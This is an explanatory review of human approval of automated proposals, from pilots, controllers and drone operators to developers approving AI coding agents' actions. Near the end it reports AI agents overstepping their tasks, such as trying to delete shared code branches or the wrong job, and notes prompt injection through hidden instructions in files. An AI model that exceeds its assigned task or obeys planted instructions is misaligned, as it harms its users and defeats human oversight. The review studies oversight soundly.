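Both agents failed on safety, although the assessors' comments record no losses of separation. NATS teaches controllers to issue instructions that will keep aircraft apart without further intervention, and that allow for weather changes or a pilot's slow response. The comments on Hawk list one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation in this way.

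By this standard, NASA's low count of separation losses in the Maximum version is incomplete evidence of safety, because an unsafe instruction can still do no harm, for instance if the pilot responds promptly. A controller approving resolutions one by one would have to catch such instructions before knowing the outcome.

Even experts with time to watch don't always agree about this. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 recorded runs, some performed by agents and others by human trainees. The average correlation between their scores was 0.59, which was far better than chance and no worse for agents' runs than for trainees'. A busy controller would have to make a similar judgement in much less time.

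The exam lets people approve the agent itself. If an agent eventually passed, the regulator or air traffic service could decide whether to let it handle certain traffic. People would then do their checking outside the busiest moments, but nobody would check each instruction before it was sent.

### Approving which flights to hand over

CODA is a European project to build a digital assistant for controllers. The assistant predicts traffic, upcoming tasks and the controller's mental state, and proposes work that an AI system could take over. *Human-Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2025) describes a simulation with four controllers in Madrid in March 2025. At the low level of autonomy, the controller had to approve each flight before the AI system took it over. At the high level, the assistant automatically handed selected flights to the AI system, and the controller could take them back.

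One approval therefore covered the handling of a whole flight. This means fewer requests, but controllers agree to hand over a flight before they can know every instruction it will receive.

CODA reduced traffic conflicts at peak times and appeared to reduce stress and fatigue. It did not significantly change mental workload, partly because controllers still had to monitor the flights they had handed over, and it had no measurable effect on how much traffic passed through the sector. CODA published a summary claiming that workload improved, but Bonelli's results don't support this. Bonelli gives only combined results for the two levels of autonomy, so they can't show whether approving each handover made the work harder.

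Veyrié and colleagues set out stricter rules for how CODA should share authority:

- **Manual:** the assistant monitors and informs, and the controller assigns the work.
- **Proactive-Light:** the assistant proposes to take over a task, and the controller must approve.
- **Proactive-Strong:** the assistant starts to take over a task and notifies the controller, who has a short time to veto it.

These rules apply only to tasks that are not critical to safety. The assistant may suggest a speed change to smooth the flow of traffic, but not to keep two aircraft apart. Controllers are always responsible for separation and for resolving conflicts, and the assistant can't take over tasks for a flight involved in a conflict.

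The assistant chooses a mode by scoring traffic, task load and mental state. Each gets a value from 1 (low) to 3 (high) for the present and another for the near future, and its score is

S = w₁ × present value + w₂ × predicted value,

where the two weights add up to 1. With equal weights, medium traffic that is about to become heavy scores 2.5. If the highest of the three scores stays above a threshold for long enough, the assistant moves up a mode. It can't enter Proactive-Strong without a reliable estimate of the controller's mental state.

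CODA replaces consent with a veto when the controller is likely to be busiest. In workshops, controllers said the planned five seconds to veto an action was "much too short" and suggested 10 or 15 seconds. They also wanted to be able to take a task back at any time before the assistant began it. These were opinions about a prototype, and only two expert controllers attended the final workshop. But a controller talking to a pilot could easily miss a five-second window and lose the chance to veto the action.

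### Is there a limit to item-by-item consent?

NASA's controllers had difficulty in the Moderate version, with a limit of 27 aircraft per sector, but managed well in the Maximum version, with a limit of 36. The Maximum version also gave every aircraft data link, automated all the routine handovers between sectors, and came last, when the controllers had the most practice. Any of these differences could have made the work easier, so we can't conclude that consent stops working at around 27 aircraft per sector.

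The number of approvals alone doesn't seem impossible to handle. The Maximum version produced 558 changes for traffic conflicts over the equivalent of 1,200 minutes of one controller's work, or about one every 129 seconds. If each had needed approval, proper checks would have filled 23 per cent of the controller's time at 30 seconds each, or 47 per cent at a minute each. Controllers in MUFASA took about five seconds on average to respond, which would have filled only 4 per cent, but the researchers had told them that every advisory would work.

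These averages do not show the busiest moments, when several requests could arrive together. A proper check probably also takes longer as the sector fills, because the new path has to clear more aircraft. Consent could therefore become unworkable well before approvals filled all of a controller's time. Because the limit depends on checking time and how closely requests bunch together, the 2012 simulation does not support setting it at a fixed number of aircraft. To find such a number, researchers would have to keep the equipment the same, require approval throughout and add traffic until controllers began to miss faulty resolutions or answer too late.

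## Consent compared with exception

A fault missed under consent is evidence against consent only if people would have been more likely to catch it under exception. NASA's simulation can't show whether they would, because too many other things changed along with the arrangement. MUFASA compared the two directly, but its controllers seldom let the time run out. Most of the other direct comparisons come from research on drones, in which one person supervises aircraft that largely fly themselves.

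### Catching an aid's false alarms

The strongest result in favour of consent comes from an experiment by Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002), summarised in McCarley and Wickens's *Human Factors Implications of UAVs in the National Airspace*. Participants supervised one, two or four simulated drones while looking for three enemy targets and one friendly one. Some worked without an aid, some under consent and some under exception. The aid was right either 100 or 95 per cent of the time.

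When the aid was imperfect, participants were more likely to detect its false alarms under consent than under exception. They also rated their own awareness of the situation higher under consent, and their ratings under exception were especially low when the aid could be wrong.

Consent also produced the best mission efficiency, which the researchers defined as enemy targets destroyed divided by missiles fired. Exception did no better than working without an aid. On this measure, a participant could destroy fewer targets and still score higher by firing fewer missiles. For example, destroying two targets with two missiles would score 1, while destroying all three with four missiles would score 0.75.

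With the imperfect aid, participants rated consent as more work than exception, but less work than having no aid. On a second workload scale, ratings rose with the number of drones when participants used consent or had no aid, but McCarley and Wickens report no such rise under exception. The extra workload of consent compared with exception may therefore grow as a person supervises more aircraft.

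The aid was right 95 per cent of the time, so each participant probably saw few false alarms. The difference in detection favours consent, but it would be more convincing if there had been more errors to detect.

### A deadline for the veto

Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2004) ran two further experiments with a less reliable aid. Participants checked images for targets, approved route changes, responded to unidentified aircraft and watched a status light. The automation helped with the images and routes. Under exception, it acted unless the participant overrode it in time.

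| | First experiment | Second experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Drones** | 2 or 4 | 4 |
| **Aid right about images** | 75% or 98% | 75% or 98% |
| **Aid right about routes** | 75% or 100% | 75% or 100% |
| **Time to override, images** | 40 seconds | 15 or 40 seconds |
| **Time to override, routes** | 15 seconds | 10 or 15 seconds |

The first experiment found no consistent difference between consent and exception. Participants often carried out the recommendation themselves before the automation could act, particularly when they had only two drones. The researchers suspected that the time limits were too long, so in the second experiment they shortened the limits and made the route task harder.

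With the shorter limits, participants under exception reported a higher workload and did worse on both tasks. They also finished faster than in any other condition, which suggests they were rushing. The time limit made little difference to workload ratings under consent, so the veto deadline itself probably put participants under pressure in the exception condition.

This result casts some doubt on the idea that exception relieves a busy person, because anyone who still wants to check each action must do so before the deadline. The five-second veto planned for CODA also looks very short by comparison, although checking a drone's route is a different task from checking an airliner's speed change.

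McCarley and Wickens don't give the number of participants in any of Ruff's three experiments or say whether they were pilots. The results are therefore better evidence about the two arrangements than about how well professionals would cope with them.

### Students who answered in four seconds

Reynolds (2009), in *The Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences*, tested eight student pilots, eight air traffic control students and eight human factors students at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University. Each supervised a simulated drone flight under both consent and exception. An aid marked threatening vehicles in 15 images and was right 80 per cent of the time. Under exception, the aid processed an image after 15 seconds unless the student processed it first or pressed a button for more time.

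Reynolds found no significant difference between consent and exception on any measure. Students judged 95.5 per cent of images correctly under consent and 95.6 per cent under exception. Those training as pilots did not do significantly better than the others.

The null result is fairly precise even though the experiment had only 24 participants. Reynolds's error estimates give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about two percentage points either side of zero for the difference in accuracy. The problem is that the students did practically the same thing in both conditions. They took less than four seconds on average to process an image, and no student let the automation act more than once. They had a good reason not to, because there was a $100 prize for the best performer.

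The students also caught more than three-quarters of the aid's errors. The aid was wrong on 20 per cent of images, but the students were wrong on only about 4.5 per cent, even if all their mistakes were errors by the aid that they missed. But they told Reynolds that most images were easy to judge at a glance, so this doesn't suggest that people would do as well with a faulty route or clearance.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *The Effect of Level of Automation and Operator-to-Vehicle Ratio on Operator Workload*, Wasson (2005) used the same scenario and an equally reliable aid, but with separate groups for consent and exception. Wasson wanted to know whether the best number of drones per person differs between the two. According to Reynolds, participants judged 89 per cent of images correctly under consent and 88 per cent under exception. They took an average of 4.6 seconds under consent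 and 6.0 under exception.

The slower average probably includes images that participants left to the automation. If they otherwise worked as quickly as under consent, they would have had to let the 15 seconds run out on about 13 per cent of images. If the aid was right on 80 per cent of those, overall accuracy would fall from 89 per cent to just under 88, close to the observed result. This estimate is reconstructed from averages, but it suggests that leaving a modest share of images to the automation might barely affect the score, because participants were only slightly more accurate than the aid on the images they judged themselves.

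*Effects of System Automation Management Strategies and Multi-mission Operator-to-vehicle Ratio* (Liu, Wasson and Vincenzi, 2009) describes the aims of its experiment in almost the same words as Wasson's thesis. It probably reports the same experiment and shouldn't count as separate support.

### The proposals nobody answers

When nobody answers a proposal, consent delays sound actions and exception lets faulty ones through. Suppose a share f of proposals is faulty, a faulty action costs L if it goes ahead, and a sound action costs D if nobody approves it in time. The average cost of an unanswered proposal is

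(1 − f)D under consent, and fL under exception.

Consent does less harm than exception on average when fL > (1 − f)D, or L/D > (1 − f)/f. If 20 per cent of proposals are faulty, as in Reynolds's experiment, a faulty action has to do more than 4 times as much harm as a missed sound one. If 1 per cent are faulty, it has to do more than 99 times as much.

In this comparison, which arrangement is better doesn't depend on the number of unanswered proposals. Being busy makes the choice matter more, but it can change which arrangement is better only if it also changes the mix of proposals or how much harm errors or delays do. The comparison gives some support to pilots' shift towards exception for urgent clearances, since urgency makes delay more harmful.

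But the calculation assumes that people check equally well under both arrangements when they do answer. Ruff's experiments suggest that they don't always.

The table compares the drone experiments that ran both arrangements. A blank means there is no result to compare.

| Experiment | Time | Faults and accuracy | Awareness | Workload |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Ruff and colleagues, 2002** | | More false alarms caught under consent | Higher under consent | Higher under consent with the imperfect aid |
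| **Ruff and colleagues, 2004, first experiment** | No consistent difference | No consistent difference | | No consistent difference |
| **Ruff and colleagues, 2004, short veto limits** | Fastest under exception | Worse performance under exception | | Higher under exception |
| **Wasson, images** | Consent 4.6 s, exception 6.0 s | Consent 89% correct, exception 88% | | |
| **Reynolds, images** | Consent 3.5 s, exception 3.7 s | Consent 95.5% correct, exception 95.6% | Consent 4.15 out of 5, exception 4.19 | Consent 37.8 out of 100, exception 38.6 |

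The awareness figures are self-ratings. Reynolds noted that students who missed an event often had no way of knowing it, so they could still rate their awareness highly.

### Weapons that fire unless someone objects

In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), each participant had four simulated drones and a schedule of targets to destroy. At three levels of automation, the participant had to arm and fire the weapons. At the fourth, the automation gave up to 30 seconds' warning, then did both unless the participant vetoed the action.

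This exception level performed best on several measures, but it also led to more attacks that mistakenly destroyed friendly targets. Orders could change during a mission, so an attack that was right when scheduled might be wrong by the time the drone arrived. Participants who had to fire by hand could avoid the mistake by doing nothing, whereas under exception they had to notice the problem and object.

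None of the other three levels was strictly management by consent. One recommended delaying some attacks to avoid busy periods, but left the participant to request the delay. It produced the worst performance, because participants tried to perfect the whole schedule and became overwhelmed. The experiment therefore shows the harm that can result when nobody uses a veto, but not how requests for approval would have compared.

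The Patriot missile system offers a similar choice. According to *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, an operator must approve each launch in the semi-automatic mode but has about 15 seconds to veto a launch in the automatic mode. Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado in March 2003 and an American F/A-18 in April.

Cummings and colleagues link these incidents to the automatic mode. They argue that 15 seconds was too short to rule out false targets on the screen or to check by other means whether an aircraft was friendly. They also describe poor training standards and unclear procedures, so the mode was not the only problem. An operator in the semi-automatic mode would have seen the same false targets and might have approved the launch, but the missile would not have launched without that approval.

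Exception doesn't remove the limit on how many vehicles one person can supervise either. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, modelled the time that drones spend waiting for their operator, including time when the operator hasn't realised that a drone needs attention. Even under exception, such lapses cut the predicted number of drones per operator by 36 per cent compared with a model that ignored waiting.

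### Taking over when the automation misses something

A person managing by exception may also have to deal with a problem that the automation doesn't report. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 204 students at the University of Western Australia. In a simplified air traffic control task, half the students used a lower degree of automation and half used a higher one.

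- **Lower degree, 102 students:** the automation highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths. Students had to judge whether each pair would come too close, then click on both aircraft to make one of them climb.
- **Higher degree, 102 students:** the automation resolved traffic conflicts by itself, making one aircraft climb and recording this in a log. Students had to step in only when it failed to act.

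Both groups also accepted aircraft entering the sector and handed off those leaving it. Over three 30-minute sessions, they faced 30 traffic conflicts, and the automation missed the same six for each group. The automation gave no warning when it failed, and the display still showed it as active.

Students with the lower degree of automation were faster to resolve the conflicts that the automation missed. They had been judging pairs of aircraft throughout the session, including 18 near misses that needed no action, while the other group could leave most of this work to the automation. The result fits Wickens's comparison of automation to a tree, which falls harder the taller it is.

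It supports consent only indirectly. The lower degree of automation showed students where to look but did not propose a manoeuvre for them to approve. They had to work out whether there was a conflict, which could keep them more involved than accepting or rejecting a finished solution would.

Requiring consent also can't directly prevent such failures, because when the automation fails to detect a traffic conflict, it makes no proposal for the controller to refuse. Requiring consent could help only by keeping the controller familiar enough with the traffic to notice the conflict unaided.

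Students in both groups resolved fewer of the missed conflicts when their workload or fatigue was higher than usual for them, and more when their trust in the automation was. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, higher trust had made students slower to respond, so trust seems an unreliable signal for deciding when to give a person more control.

### Stepping in too early or too late

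In the forms of exception tested in the drone experiments, the automation announced an action and the participant had a fixed time to object. Controllers would have a more difficult task under the plans for free flight, because pilots would choose their own routes and controllers would step in only when they judged that the pilots could not handle a situation.

In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods (1999) asked four controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher to work through such a situation. The controllers had nearly 14 years' experience on average. The researchers briefed the group on the proposed rules and showed them a static radar picture of two crossing streams of traffic. One aircraft had lost its radio, and perhaps its altitude reporting, just after starting to climb.

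The controllers didn't know how high the silent aircraft would climb or where it would land. One suggested taking control of all the incoming traffic, but others objected that this would be a "mad scramble" and would space the aircraft farther apart than necessary. Another proposed that every pilot announce each manoeuvre in advance, which would have flooded a busy controller with messages. They also considered controlling only the aircraft at the front of the stream, but nobody knew what those behind would do. Even warning the other pilots seemed of little use when nobody knew where the silent aircraft was going.

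In the end, one controller asked, "do we have to do anything?" Another pointed out that the pilots would have a better view of the aircraft on their own displays. The group never agreed on when to step in, how many aircraft to control or how closely to control them.

Dekker and Woods argue that these decisions depend on each other. A controller who acts early doesn't yet know which aircraft the problem will affect, so has to restrict many, perhaps unnecessarily. Waiting lets the controller concentrate on the few in danger, but leaves little time to give them the detailed instructions they need. Other incidents in the same series of studies, such as thunderstorms and a loss of cabin pressure, produced the same pattern.

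With an automatic alarm, whoever sets the threshold decides when the controller should step in. An alarm that sounds early warns the controller about situations that pilots would have resolved, while one that sounds late leaves the controller to take over in the middle of an emergency. The controller needs to know both that a traffic conflict exists and whether the pilots are already dealing with it.

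Experience may not teach controllers much about when to step in. After a close call, a controller is likely to step in earlier next time. But if the aircraft then stay safely apart, the controller can't tell whether stepping in was necessary. After several interventions that seemed unnecessary, the controller may wait longer again, until the next close call.

Dekker and Woods did not run a consent condition, and a discussion around a still picture can't show how often controllers would misjudge the timing in live traffic. The participants had also only just learned the rules. Yet even with no time limit and the chance to consult each other, they couldn't settle on a response. A request for consent would at least have given them a particular action to judge at a particular moment, although the automation would have had to analyze the problem well enough to propose one.

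To make exception more workable, Dekker and Woods suggest that automation should report when a situation is becoming harder to manage, before it reaches its limit. The controller could then ask why and step in gradually. They did not test this idea. In heavy traffic, the reports might become a burden. One of their controllers said "I couldn't care less!" when imagining a stream of messages from pilots while handling an emergency.

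## What the experiments can and cannot say about oversight by approval

Many people who approve a machine's proposals work outside aviation, such as developers who let a program delete files or doctors who read scans that software has already labelled. How far the aviation results apply to them depends partly on what the experiments could measure. The table compares the main experiments. A blank means there is no fixed time limit.

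| Experiment | Participants | Proposals | Seconds to answer | Share faulty | Failure it could reveal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Olson and Sarter** | 30 Boeing 757 pilots | Clearances during descent | Varied | One conflict in each of 8 descents | Missed faults |
| **Hahn and Hansman** | 9 airline pilots | Changes of clearance | | 2 in 5 | Missed faults |
| **Layton and colleagues** | 30 airline pilots | Routes around storms | | 1 in 4 | Missed faults |
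| **Pritchett, helicopter** | 12 pilots | Advice on system failures | | 1 in 14 | Missed faults |
| **MUFASA** | 16 controllers | Resolution advisories | 15 | None | Wrongful rejections |
| **Trapsilawati and colleagues** | 48 people with some air traffic control experience | Resolution advisories | | 1 in 6 | Neither separately |
| **NASA, Moderate version** | 5 controllers | Resolutions on request | | Unknown | Neither separately |
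| **Reynolds** | 24 students | Labels on drone images | 15 under exception | 1 in 5 | Both, in a single score |
| **Pharmer and colleagues** | 128 students | Turns to avoid another ship | 8 | 1 in 8, then 1 in 4 | Both |

Only the ship experiments measured both how often people accepted faulty proposals and how often they rejected sound ones, and their participants were psychology students. Each experiment with licensed pilots or controllers could reveal only one of these failures. We therefore can't calculate how well professionals tell sound proposals from faulty ones, because that requires both rates from the same people doing the same task.

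### How precise the figures are

Thirty airline pilots is a large group for a simulator study but a small sample. Suppose that half of the pilots in *Management by consent in human-machine systems* had detected a particular conflict. The usual 95 per cent interval for a proportion p from n people is

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.5 and n = 30, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 32 to 68 per cent.

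Each pilot flew eight descents, which makes 240 responses, but they are not all independent because a careful pilot tends to be careful every time. If r is the correlation between one pilot's responses, the 240 responses give about as much information as 240/(1 + 7r) independent ones. With r = 0.2 that is 100, and the interval for the average over all eight conflicts is about 10 points either way, compared with 18 for any single conflict.

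Comparing groups takes even more people. With two groups of 15 pilots and detection rates near 50 per cent, the difference between the groups would have a margin of error of about 36 percentage points. Even if all 30 pilots caught a fault, the true miss rate could still be nearly 10 per cent. Showing that it was below 1 per cent would take about 300 pilots with no misses.

Sampling error can make a rate look too high or too low. But small experiments that find a significant difference tend to overestimate it, because only a large difference is significant in a small sample.

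### Which way the other limits pull

Faults are probably much more common in experiments like Hahn and Hansman's than at work, so these experiments probably overstate both how many faults people catch at work and how many sound proposals they reject. Participants who expect a trick before seeing one bias the results in the same direction. MUFASA's researchers instead told controllers that every advisory would work. If the controllers had thought an advisory might be dangerous, they could well have rejected more of their own solutions than the quarter they did.

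Testing one person at a time makes approval look weaker than it would be with a crew, though perhaps not by much. Suppose each of two pilots misses 40 per cent of faults. If they judged independently, the pair would miss only 16 per cent. If the second pilot caught only a quarter of what the first missed, the pair would miss 30 per cent. Olson observed that two pilots tend to share the same understanding, which suggests the second case is more realistic. Controllers are a further check, as the North Atlantic reports showed.

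Short sessions could bias the results either way. People may stop checking proposals carefully after months of sound ones, and an afternoon in a simulator can't reproduce that. But people also struggle with unfamiliar screens and would get better with practice. Testing a system before it enters service adds to this problem, since designers may later improve the display and airlines may write procedures for it. Real danger might also make people more careful than they are in a simulator.

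Nobody has measured these biases well enough to correct for them. They matter less when the same people respond to different kinds of fault under the same conditions, because a bias that raises or lowers every detection rate may not change which faults people miss most often. Olson and Sarter's finding that implementation conflicts are especially hard to detect is therefore more likely to hold outside the simulator than any particular detection rate.

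### When faults are rare

In an invented example, a reviewer judges 10,000 proposals, of which 1 per cent are faulty. The reviewer catches 60 per cent of the faulty ones and rejects 5 per cent of the sound ones.

| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Sound** | 9,405 | 495 | 9,900 |
| **Faulty** | 40 | 60 | 100 |

There are 40 missed faults and 495 wrongful rejections. Only 60 of the 555 rejections, about 11 per cent, are justified.

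Real people have produced almost the same error rates. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as booking travel and sending messages, and had to approve or refuse each of its 18 actions. They refused 59.6 per cent of the actions that went beyond the assigned task and 5.9 per cent of those the task required. About 87 per cent of their refusals were justified, but only because 7 of the 18 actions went beyond the task. If 1 per cent of the actions had done so, about 9 per cent of refusals would have been justified at the same error rates.

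A reviewer who finds that nine rejections in ten were mistaken will probably start to reject less often. In the invented example, d′ is about 1.9. If the reviewer's ability stays the same but wrongful rejections fall from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, detection falls from 60 per cent to 33 per cent. The reviewer then makes only 99 wrongful rejections but misses 67 faults. Rejecting less often may still be sensible if rejections cause serious problems and most faults do little harm.

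Psychologists have found a similar effect in visual searches such as baggage screening, where people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. The evidence from people judging proposals is thinner. The students in Pharmer and colleagues' experiments refused a larger share of the wrong recommendations in the second experiment, where wrong recommendations were twice as common as in the first. They did not refuse more of the correct recommendations, so they had not simply become more willing to refuse. But the two experiments also differed in other ways, which may explain the result.

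*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how quickly vigilance might fade. In the study, 36 programmers each used an AI agent to write six short pieces of code. Two of the six were correct, two failed an automatic check, and two had a hidden defect that passed the check. The programmers resolved 28 of 71 hidden defects. They resolved 12 of 24 when the hidden defect came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the two.

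The difference remained significant after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but the 11 cases came from just six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. The programmers also had little sense of when they had failed, rating their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect.

### People approving what AI agents do

AI coding agents provide much more data on consent because they ask for it so often. They pause for a developer's permission before actions such as running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its agent approve 97 per cent of these requests. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 per cent.

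A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most of the requests may be sound. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes software at OpenAI that reviews an agent's requests in place of the user. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 would have needed a person's approval, and the software refused 7 of them. If only those 7 were faulty, a person who refused 3 per cent of the 720 would refuse about 22, roughly three times as many as they should. But the software may have missed faults or refused sound actions, so the 7 refusals don't give the true fault rate.

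Anthropic's experiment with planted faults is more informative. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers to work with the agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 sessions (13.6 per cent). With so many testers, the sampling error is about 2 percentage points either way. Anthropic's classifier, which reviews actions automatically, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

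The testers added little to the classifier, catching only 6 of the 116 commands it let through, about 5 per cent. A person and a program can apparently miss many of the same faults, much as two pilots can.

The 13.6 per cent probably underestimates the figure for developers working on their own projects, because the testers used a test environment and had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing manual approval with its classifier, and it doesn't report how many safe commands the testers refused. In an earlier test on 10,000 real actions by its employees, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent. It also missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

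Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. This fits the idea that people stop checking after a long run of sound proposals. Tiredness could also explain the drop, and testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use AI agents, and 64 per cent said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The figure was 61 per cent among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code the agent wrote, so their care with the code did not reliably extend to the actions that produced it. Among developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents, the figure was 70 per cent, compared with 43 per cent among the others.

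These answers show uncritical approval rather than missed faults, since many of the actions may have been harmless. The researchers also discarded almost two-thirds of the 583 submissions, mostly because people completed the survey too quickly. But the result about awareness fits earlier evidence that warnings alone don't make people check the right things.

#### Asking less often

Yan tested whether fewer requests would leave people more attention for each one. A second group of 35 first set a rule for each of four kinds of action, choosing between "always allow", "always ask" and "never allow". The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but the group stopped only 40 per cent of the faulty actions, compared with about 60 per cent among people who judged every action. The group had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the faulty actions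 they saw. Yan assigned some of this group without randomisation, to even out the numbers, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Software can also choose which requests a person sees. Suppose it flags 90 per cent of the faulty proposals in the invented example and 0.4 per cent of the sound ones. The reviewer then has about 130 proposals to judge instead of 10,000. With the same error rates as before, the reviewer stops 54 of the 90 flagged faults. Overall, 46 faults get through, slightly more than the original 40, and wrongful rejections fall from 495 to 2.

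Yan's third group gives little reason to expect the reviewer to do better than that, even though more than two-thirds of the flagged proposals would be faulty. In that group, a model allowed 8 of the 18 actions and sent the other 10, including all 7 faulty ones, to people for review. The 44 people stopped 53.9 per cent of the faulty actions, no better than those who judged all 18.

The software could also block everything it flagged without asking. In the example, it would then miss only 10 faults but block 40 sound proposals. Asking a person would let through 38 of those sound proposals, but also 36 more faulty ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful the faults are.

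### Easier and harder than in the cockpit

Pilots hold licences and train on their type of aircraft, while anyone can use an AI agent. Expertise helps. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, beginners in the programming language resolved 17 per cent of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced ones 57 per cent. However, the experiment included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

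The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) cites a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly at every level of experience.

A person approving an agent's actions usually has more time than a pilot or controller, because the agent can wait for an answer while an aircraft keeps flying. But people don't necessarily use the extra time. In Yan's study, participants who judged every action spent about eight seconds on each, not much longer than the controllers in MUFASA. Dissanayake and colleagues' programmers spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though part of that difference is probably the time it took to fix the defect.

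Many of an agent's actions are easier to undo than a pilot's manoeuvre. A developer can restore an earlier version of a file, but can't recall a password that the agent has published. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study, found that software practitioners care about whether they can undo an action and find out afterwards what happened. Approving a reversible action after a quick look can be reasonable, so an experiment that counts every missed fault equally may make people look more careless than they are.

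A large number of requests makes approval harder. Anthropic estimates that its permission prompts require dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, while the Boeing 747 crews in Martin and colleagues' simulator received about 16 clearances on a flight. Timing also matters, because an early check can stop an agent from building on a mistake. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports an experiment with 48 participants in which asking for confirmation at intermediate steps reduced completion time by 13.54 per cent, and 81 per cent of participants preferred it.

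An AI agent's proposals are often harder to read than a clearance, which uses a small set of standard phrases. A command may run a program whose contents aren't in the request. Still, some faults resemble those in aviation. In one case Anthropic describes, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code project. The agent tried to delete copies on a shared server, though the user may have meant only the local ones. Olson and Sarter would call this an implementation conflict in which the automation does more than expected. Another agent, told to cancel a job, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, which resembles the selection of the wrong radio beacon at Cali.

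People may check more carefully when they can compare a proposal with what they wanted. Anthropic's users reject 39 per cent of the plans its agent presents but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Users probably rejected some of those plans because they had changed their minds or preferred another approach, not because they had found a fault. Users who approve a plan also do not see the individual actions, as when CODA's controllers handed over a whole flight. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected line-by-line changes to the code were less likely to approve four kinds of sensitive or risky action without close review.

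A longer record of the agent's work doesn't automatically solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people verify such records. Checking was difficult partly because agents make assumptions and users' idea of a correct result can change along the way.

An attacker can also make an AI agent propose something harmful by hiding instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. The aviation experiments did not test this danger. Olson and Sarter's faulty clearances were hard to spot, but nobody wrote them to deceive the pilot.

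Developers who approve commands therefore seem to miss faults for similar reasons to pilots, but not necessarily at similar rates. Both groups confirm what they expected and overlook side effects that the screen doesn't show. But the detection rates of Boeing 757 pilots can't predict how many dangerous commands a developer will catch, because the two groups differ in their training, the time they have, the number of requests they review and the kind of fault they need to find.

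### What regulators ask of human approval

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) divides AI systems by how much authority they have. In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, EASA describes three levels:

- **Level 1:** the system assists, and the person makes every decision and carries out every action.
- **Level 2:** the system can choose and carry out actions, while the person has full oversight and can override it at any time.
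- **Level 3:** the system has full authority, with a person monitoring remotely or not involved at all.

Management by consent seems to belong in Level 2, because the system carries out the action once a person approves it. But Level 2 also includes systems that decide automatically under a person's supervision, which is closer to management by exception. So a Level 2 system may or may not have to wait for approval.

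In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that regulators ask whether the person's expected role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. The question is worth asking about a system in which a controller must check a resolution in five seconds.

EASA also suggests that some AI tools may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output. The experiments give reason to interpret "independently" strictly. A dispatcher whose view of the weather already depends on the computer's suggestion isn't checking the output independently, and neither is a pilot who relies on the same faulty data as the flight management computer.

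These documents are guidance, and binding rules are still in preparation. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications, which it describes as a response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the EU AI Act. In June 2026 it released a proposed third issue of the concept paper for comment, extending it to Level 3 (EASA, 2026).

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. This last requirement is probably the weakest safeguard, since the 2010 review of automation bias found that training or instructions could not prevent the bias.

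Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. It comes closest to doing so for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. With some exceptions for policing and border control, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. Separate verification matters for the same reason that Baker and colleagues wanted both pilots to read a message silently first.

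The article doesn't set a minimum share of faults that reviewers must catch. A provider could show that oversight is effective by planting faulty proposals among sound ones and reporting how often reviewers approve the faulty ones and reject the sound ones, but a regulator would also have to decide what error rates were acceptable.

### Does approval mainly shift the blame?

If people miss most faults, requiring their approval may do more to protect the organisation than the public. The designer decides what appears on the screen and the employer decides how much time is available to review it, but the person who pressed the button looks responsible. EASA holds that the user of a Level 2 system remains accountable. That may seem unfair to a pilot whose computer deleted altitude limits without drawing attention to the change.

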